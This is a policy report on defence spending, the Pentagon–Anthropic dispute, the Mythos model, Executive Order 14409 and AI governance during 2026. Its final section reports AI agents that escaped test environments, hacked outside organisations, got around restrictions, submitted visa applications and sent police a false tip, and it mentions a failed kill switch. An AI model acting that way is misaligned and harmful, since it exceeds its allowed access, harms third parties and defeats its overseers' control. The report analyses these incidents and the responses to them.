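Defence spending by EU member states rose from about €215 billion in 2021 to €343 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the Commission published a plan to raise up to €800 billion more. It hoped national governments would borrow €650 billion of this once it relaxed their budget limits, and the other €150 billion was loans. Germany changed its constitution the same month so that it could borrow for defence. Borrowing lets governments buy weapons without cutting other spending in the same year, though the interest competes with other spending later.

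Some governments said which programmes they were cutting to pay for defence or support Ukraine. In February 2025 Keir Starmer promised to raise British defence spending to 2.5 percent of national income by 2027, funded by reducing overseas aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. In February 2024 EU leaders revised the EU budget to support Ukraine, taking €2.1 billion from the research programme Horizon Europe and €1 billion from EU4Health. Horizon Europe funds much of the EU's research on trustworthy AI, so this cut came closest to a direct loss for AI safety. It applied to the whole programme, however, and it is unclear how much of the money would have gone to safety. The Commission set up the AI Office within days of the deal.

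The AI Security Institute's planned budget falls slightly after 2025–26, the first financial year after Starmer's announcement, but no published document attributes the fall to defence spending. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which will use AI to connect sensors with weapons. This sum is over fifteen times the institute's annual budget, but it came from a defence budget that was growing anyway.

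### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls were a security measure from the start. Officials said China could use such chips for military systems, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance, and did not mention loss of control or accidents. Many safety advocates also support the controls, because they limit who can train the largest models.

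The war in Ukraine influenced how Washington restricted chip sales to China more than the idea of restricting them. After the invasion, Washington blocked sales to Russia of goods that foreign factories made with American technology, and it applied a similar rule to China eight months later. But it had already used this kind of rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and the National Security Commission on AI had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. The controls have also been less fixed than their security rationale would suggest. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that Biden's rules had barred, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

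Congress has been willing to fund the enforcement of export controls. The Senate Appropriations Committee would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, $414.2 million in fiscal 2027, more than double its 2025 budget of $191 million. Chips are only part of the bureau's work, but its budget is still far larger than that of CAISI, which is funded by the same annual bill and was capped at $10 million for 2026.

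### Declarations that bind nobody

Governments have made several international promises about military AI. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. The US government published its own declaration that week, and it had more than 50 supporters by the end of 2024. A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that China did not endorse. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the resulting document, not including the United States or China.

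Support fell as armies used more AI. The war in Ukraine cannot fully explain the decline, because the American government led the effort during the war's first three years. The change of president fits the timing better, since the United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against a later one in 2025. Declarations of this kind have no legal force, and a new government can abandon one without formally withdrawing. The promises that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen about human control of military AI are weaker still, because the American version is not in writing.

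### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of what followed on the appeals court's opinion.

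In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the war with Iran began the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

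Pentagon officials said that they did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government over military policy. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyers argued in court that the military and its contractors could not depend on a company that might withdraw its service because of its views.

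Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not caught up with AI that can build profiles of Americans from data that government agencies may lawfully buy. Anthropic told the courts that it could not switch off a model once the military was running it on military networks. It also argued that Congress had written the supply chain law against hostile states and saboteurs, and that the government was punishing an American company for disagreeing with it.

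Both sides had a point about dependence. An army that builds a product into its operations needs to know that the product will keep working, and a buyer may always choose a supplier with easier terms. Those are reasons to end a contract, but the designation also barred other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after Trump's order, suggests that the limits were negotiable. It accepted lawful use as the general standard but, according to OpenAI, also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

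Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite answers.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August as unconstitutional retaliation, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after naming it a risk, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The other designation was still in force, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, replied that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

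The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation two to one on 25 September. The statute defines a supply chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". The majority held that these words do not require bad motives, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception by "nefarious actors". She argued that the majority's reading makes a risk of any contractor willing to enforce contract terms the department finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sides with her and warns other contractors. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, both investors in Anthropic, but its summary of the two opinions is detailed and fair to the majority.

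Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed three earlier rulings that favoured the executive, though that is a small number of cases on which to base a prediction.

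Anthropic's limits were a company's commitment, but the dispute over them bears on government policy because the American approach to AI safety relies heavily on developers' promises. While the ruling stands, a developer that keeps its own limits on military use can lose the Pentagon and its contractors as customers. Much of the remaining protection against fully autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but is an internal Pentagon policy that a defence secretary can rewrite.

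### AI in the war with Iran

The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders used Claude in the first strikes on Iran for tasks that included assessing intelligence and identifying targets, hours after Trump ordered an end to its use. If that is right, the military depended on a tool it was about to declare a risk, which would also explain the 180 days allowed for removing it.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said in March that AI tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds and that people always decided what to strike. Outsiders cannot check how long anyone spent on each decision, and a person who approves hundreds of machine suggestions a day may exercise little of the judgment the directive requires.

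### The war's effect on British and European plans

Energy prices rose after the attack on Iran, and British ministers presented AI as part of the answer. In March the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced £500 million for AI start-ups and a new institute to study AI's effect on jobs and productivity. Learmouth (2026), in *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*, reports that she hoped the investment would make Britain more resilient to such shocks. The £500 million is almost certainly the money for Sovereign AI, a government investment unit that ministers had promised up to £500 million in June 2025, so it was not a response to the war.

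Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, also used war as a new argument for existing plans in an April speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and cited £400 million that the Ministry of Defence had reserved for British innovation, which also dated from 2025. She named the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre as reasons Britain could cope with new threats, and called the idea of pausing AI a "double betrayal".

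The war did not reduce the institute's budget. Officials had published the 2026–27 figure four months before the first strikes, and ministers announced more money in October. The war did not delay the EU's rules either. In November 2025, three months before the attack, the Commission had already proposed postponing the high-risk duties and estimated the cost of the AI Office's new tasks. Higher electricity prices are a greater problem for the data centres that both governments want than for a body whose main cost is staff.

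### Defence money and safety money

The latest American defence appropriations act, for fiscal 2026, provides $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. A separate 2025 law gave the Pentagon another $156.2 billion. Neither figure has a published subtotal for AI. Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) found an extra $3.7 billion for early-stage research, but that money covers materials, sensors and hypersonic engines as well as AI.

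Funding for autonomy is easier to track because the Pentagon has a unit for it, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which succeeded a Biden-era drone programme in 2025. DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026, and the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) calls this an increase of more than 24,000 percent. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all spending on unmanned systems for the first time, including procurement, training and maintenance previously budgeted elsewhere, so the percentage is misleading.

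Most of that request also depended on reconciliation, the procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without minority votes. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) found in August that none of the committee bills had included the $350 billion the administration wanted for the Pentagon through reconciliation. The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG $1 billion. In November the Senate committee's bill included an additional $3 billion, about a twentieth of the request.

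| Purpose | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG | $225.9 million | Additional $3 billion (Senate bill) |
| All drones and defences against them | $1.345 billion more than the president requested | $6.2 billion, including DAWG's $3 billion (Senate bill) |
| NIST's work on AI, including CAISI | At least $55 million | $73 million (president's request) |
| CAISI alone | Up to $10 million | $27 million or $28 million (president's request) |

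In 2026, the Pentagon's drone unit received at least 22 times the most CAISI could receive, and the gap would widen under the 2027 proposals. But the drone money pays for aircraft, batteries and jammers as well as software, and the table lists the Pentagon's own testing of AI systems under defence.

The war with Iran seems to have pulled defence money towards missiles more than AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that the year's operations exposed how thin American munitions stocks were, and criticises the military for being slow to buy new technology. The bill provides $47.2 billion for munitions, more than seven times the sum for drones and counter-drone systems. The war in Ukraine shaped the demand for autonomy more directly, since a Pentagon budget official cited Ukrainian drones when he defended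 the department's request.

### Did defence displace safety?

A large defence budget beside a small AI safety budget does not show that money moved from one to the other. Congress funds defence and NIST through separate bills with separate ceilings, so a senator who adds a billion dollars for drones does not take it from CAISI. Displacement could happen earlier, when party leaders divide the total between the bills. The 2027 request slightly resembles this, because the administration wanted much more for the Pentagon and less for NIST. But it also wanted a larger CAISI, which is evidence against displacement of AI safety.

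The evidence for displacement is good in the case of the British aid cut because the prime minister named both the programme that lost money and the purpose that gained it. For AI safety, comparable evidence would be a budget document that lists a safety programme as an offset for defence, a notice to Congress that an agency is moving its funds, or records of safety staff transferred to military projects. None of the public budgets examined here contains such an offset. A weaker but still useful test would compare safety budgets in countries that raised defence spending sharply with those in countries that did not, using pre-war plans as the baseline. Defence spending could also have kept safety budgets from growing, which would leave no record unless a larger budget had already been planned in writing.

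### Security gains and losses

There is better evidence that governments shifted their AI agendas from safety to security, though the wars were only one cause. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference three years into the Ukraine war, but also days after refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The British and American institutes both had narrower remits after they were renamed, and testing for weapons and cyberattack risks kept its funding.

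The change has also brought safety questions into defence law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the "appropriate levels of human judgment" rule law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could then no longer remove the rule unilaterally, though the department would still decide what "appropriate" means. The House Armed Services Committee drafted a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon. A speaker at a discussion of the drone budget, published in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, warned that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous weapons faster than Directive 3000.09 was written to handle.

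## Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and other American agencies soon asked to use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents it as a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had not built it for hacking, and attributed the ability to the model's general skill at writing and reasoning about code.

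Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. For the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, the model did nearly all the work without human guidance.

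Anthropic decided against a general release because attackers could use the same skill before anyone fixed the flaws, and because it did not yet have safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, valued at its own prices, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By 2 June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

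Some officials were suspicious because a company gets useful publicity from saying that its product is too dangerous to sell. But the maintainers of the affected software had patched the flaws that Anthropic described, and the US National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was using the model by May. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restraint could therefore give defenders a head start, but probably a short one.

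### Washington, 17 April to 20 May

On 17 April Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the government's other dealings with the company. The Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos, partly because they feared that hackers with similar tools could break into banks.

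In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, held two meetings on Mythos and similar models, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. One source said work on the plan had begun before Mythos, so the model's announcement may have sped up an existing proposal.

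During these weeks the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to several dozen more organisations, citing security concerns. Kahn calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model, because officials did not examine OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5 as closely.

On 5 May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.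 Five leading developers had now voluntarily agreed to testing. Mythos probably affected the timing of the new agreements more than their substance, because the White House had already told CAISI in July 2025 to evaluate frontier models for security risks.

The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the president might order a process under which companies could release new models only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective, so the comparison implied compulsory licensing. Wiles replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

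Officials also disagreed over who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. Kahn explains that CAISI's experts may lack the intelligence agencies' classified information or advanced hacking expertise.

On 19 May the White House showed companies a draft order, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. In the same week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters published a letter asking the president to have the government approve powerful models before release, which went much further than the draft. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 20 May that the draft put off deciding what to do if a test showed a model to be dangerous.

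### The signing that Trump abandoned

On 21 May, the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Most accounts credit David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks had attended briefings on the draft that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then called Trump to warn that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made similar calls.

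Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason for the postponement, that several chief executives could not attend. That may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why Trump criticised the order's content or why a changed text appeared twelve days later.

The calls show how few people could overturn weeks of negotiation between departments. They also complicate Khanal and colleagues' argument that the largest technology companies set the agenda in their own interest, because here the companies were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the most capable models and were already sharing them with the government, favoured the order. OpenAI's head of global affairs also wanted some form of testing to become a national requirement. The heads of two rival companies did not want the order.

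In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, but they took three objections seriously. A company that waited 90 days would ship later than a rival that did not. CAISI might lack the staff to review every model, since developers had recently released six in three months. Officials who helped choose which companies got early access could favour some over others. They judged these drawbacks worth accepting because officials without a settled process would deal with each company privately and then overreact when an attack came.

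Public opinion seems to have been on their side. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The figure probably overstates support, because the institute campaigns for stricter AI rules.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences from the May draft. The order reduced the period of government access from 90 days to 30, and it had agencies consult the commerce secretary rather than go directly to the director of NIST. One of the firm's directors, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight. On the day of the signing, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, after working with the US government for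 several weeks.

Most of the order concerns the government's own computers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their defences, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with new models in one section, which works in three steps.

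1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials.

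The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, although several summaries incorrectly count them from the public release. If the public release came a month after the partner release, the government could see the model two months before the public did.

The section on new models also says that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for them. This limit applies only to that section, so agencies kept whatever powers they had under other laws, and one used such a power ten days later.

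Sharing a model is voluntary, but a developer cannot opt out of the classification. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, objected that the NSA decides by a test that companies can neither see nor contest. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, but it also means nobody outside can tell whether officials treat companies equally.

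| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Unsigned draft, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a published amount of training computation | Those above a secret level of hacking ability | Same as the draft |
| Who decides the threshold | The president, until the Commerce Department wrote its own | The NSA's director | The NSA's director |
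| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and the developer's own tests | The model itself, up to 90 days before trusted partners get it | The model itself, up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| Main dangers | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the text rules out licensing | None, and the text rules out licensing |

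The May column follows the text that Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published.

Agencies had to carry out Executive Order 14409 with existing appropriations, and the budget office had to look for existing grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding software flaws. The order doesn't mention CAISI, whose funding ceiling stayed at $10 million. The Next Web reported that a White House official said the voluntary framework was ready by the deadline at the start of August. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it.

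### Compulsion within ten days

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5, which was open to the public, and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign citizen could use either model, including foreign citizens who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

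Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders had mostly Anthropic's account to judge by.

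The legal basis was new and rather weak. Mayer Brown's lawyers write that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or treated using one over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. The department also restricted users from every country under a rule against helping foreign military intelligence, which applies to countries such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

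The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

OpenAI faced similar pressure without a legal order. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Axios reported that the administration lifted the limits by 8 July, after CAISI had tested the model. Although CAISI had lost the formal contest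 to run the new system, it was the body with a working arrangement for testing models.

In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that a White House without a settled process would improvise under pressure. It did so within three weeks, though there had been no major attack and Trump had already signed the order.

### Europe waits for access

European banks and governments relied on software in which Mythos Preview had found flaws, but for weeks no EU institution could use the model. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were among those asking for access, The Next Web reported. In May Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman then said the AI Office would obtain access, if it needed to, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association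 of privacy professionals. OpenAI used the opportunity to offer the Commission one of its own models.

After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos Preview. ENISA could not yet use the model, although press reports presented the offer as a settled agreement. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the two sides still had to agree on terms and secure arrangements.

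The American letter of 12 June came two weeks after the San Francisco meeting. It covered foreign users everywhere, so ENISA would have needed a licence too. The French AI and Digital Council saw the letter as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" over AI in Europe, and called for more European independence. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The AI Office's new powers may have helped it get access, though by then Anthropic was free to serve foreign customers again.

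### Britain had access, and China was the rival

On 16 June a minister told the Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of only a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief). In this case, Britain got access through voluntary cooperation earlier than the EU did, which had a binding law whose enforcement powers had not yet started.

On 22 April, fifteen days after Anthropic's announcement, British ministers also called on AI companies to help with national cyber defence and promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including among small businesses (UK government, 2026). That is £30 million a year, half the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget. The money goes through existing schemes, and the department that ran some of them closed three months later. Mythos was not the only reason for the funding, since the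 security minister told a conference that day that nationally significant cyber incidents had more than doubled in a year.

By June ministers were quoting a much larger sum, £1.6 billion for "sovereign" AI, and one cited it in the Lords when answering questions about AI and national security. It consisted of £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan, neither of which pays for testing models or responding to attacks.

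China featured in this episode mostly as an argument in other countries' debates. Sacks warned that testing would help China catch up, Trump repeated the point, and the Commerce Department cited Chinese military intelligence in its letter. No Chinese organisation was among the launch partners. Mythos may have made it easier for Trump and Xi to agree on an AI dialogue in May, but Xi had raised the idea before Anthropic's announcement.

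### Did Trump return to Biden's policy?

Axios noted in May that many of the ideas the White House was considering had been in the order that Trump revoked on his first day. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) sees the June order as a shift towards hands-on oversight, and notes that classified review of frontier models remained after the cut from 90 days to 30. In both 2023 and 2026, officials concluded that the government should know what the most capable models can do before their public release.

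The administration rejects the comparison. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Sacks praised the order on the day of the signing because it expressly forbids a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The text supports them, since it covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, and it does not require any company to report anything. Tech Policy Press goes further and disputes that classified evaluation by an intelligence agency is a safety review, because the public does not learn what the agency finds out about a model's capabilities.

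As written, Executive Order 14409 is a narrower cybersecurity measure with voluntary terms, but Trump's officials went further during the same month. They forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold one back, whereas Biden's order had let every company release its models whenever it liked, provided it reported on them.

These limits controlled releases more tightly than Biden's policy had, but they were a weaker safety commitment. Biden's order set a published threshold, and every developer above it had to report. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had no published standard to check their models against. The officials who imposed the limits removed them within three weeks, and no law or published rule required them to treat the next model the same way.

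## The AI agent incidents of July to December 2026

The limits the White House improvised in June 2026 applied to models that companies were releasing or about to release. The incidents that began in July mostly involved AI agents that their developers were still testing or using internally. Government testing schemes had little bearing on that stage because they assessed what a model could do once other people had it, not how a company ran its own experiments.

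### What the companies disclosed

Developers test agents in closed computer systems that should give them little or no access to real targets. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test and hacked another company. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

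Breese lists reports of cyberattacks by agents on public bodies in the United States, Canada and Australia, where an OpenAI agent hacked the health insurer Medicare. On 9 October Anthropic said that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US agencies, during tests and internal use. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One test model submitted visa applications. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders in July. Fortune reported that the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to notice and report the tip.

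Anthropic described the impact as minimal, which is fair given the damage known so far. The delay is more troubling, because the company did not know for weeks that its own model had contacted the police. Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on sale since October 2025, so the problem was not confined to the newest systems. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the companies, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents the companies missed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

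These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT or Mythos Preview did, because they had already harmed identifiable victims. They still depart from it in one respect, since the public often learned of an incident weeks later, from the company responsible.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards.

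OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, more completely than before, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A kill switch had also failed, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It had also begun to require a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. Anthropic continued training but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

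Both companies made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them. But the changes are the most specific safety measures anyone took in response to the incidents, and they address the stage at which the incidents occurred.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that the leading companies were not acting responsibly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

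David Sacks, who was advising Trump again, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the largest firms shape to keep out rivals. The companies did have commercial reasons to prefer a rule for everyone, because a company that pauses alone loses ground. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Basu, its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. However, some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic heavily, and a government power to stop training would affect the leading company first.

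### Washington: an accord and a new name

Trump at first rejected the call for a slowdown. His supporters already distrusted Amodei, whom Basu describes as a "MAGA bogeyman". But on 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House to sign a safety document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made safety promises to Biden's White House in 2023, are not among the listed signatories.

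Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in detail.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
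2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The 2023 promises concentrated on testing models before release. On paper, the new accord goes further by also covering training, when agents had escaped, and by making directors answerable for the result.

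Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it includes no penalties. According to TechSpot, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. The public can learn little from an auditor whom the company picks and pays and whose report stays private. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

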